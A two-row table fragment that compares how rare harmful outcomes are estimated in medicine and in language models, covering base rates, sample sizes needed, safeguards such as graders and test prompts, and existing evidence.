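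| Medicine | From over one in ten for death in sepsis to below one in 1,000 for some drug reactions | Thousands of records, few of which match a new policy | 3,000 matching patients without a reaction for a rate below one in 1,000 | Pessimistic learning; dose limits; a doctor's approval | No risk-averse policy known in routine care |
| Language models | Unknown, possibly below one in a million | Millions of cheap replies | 3 million correctly scored harmless replies for a rate below one in a million | Automatic graders; provocative test prompts | Fine-tuning experiments on real models |
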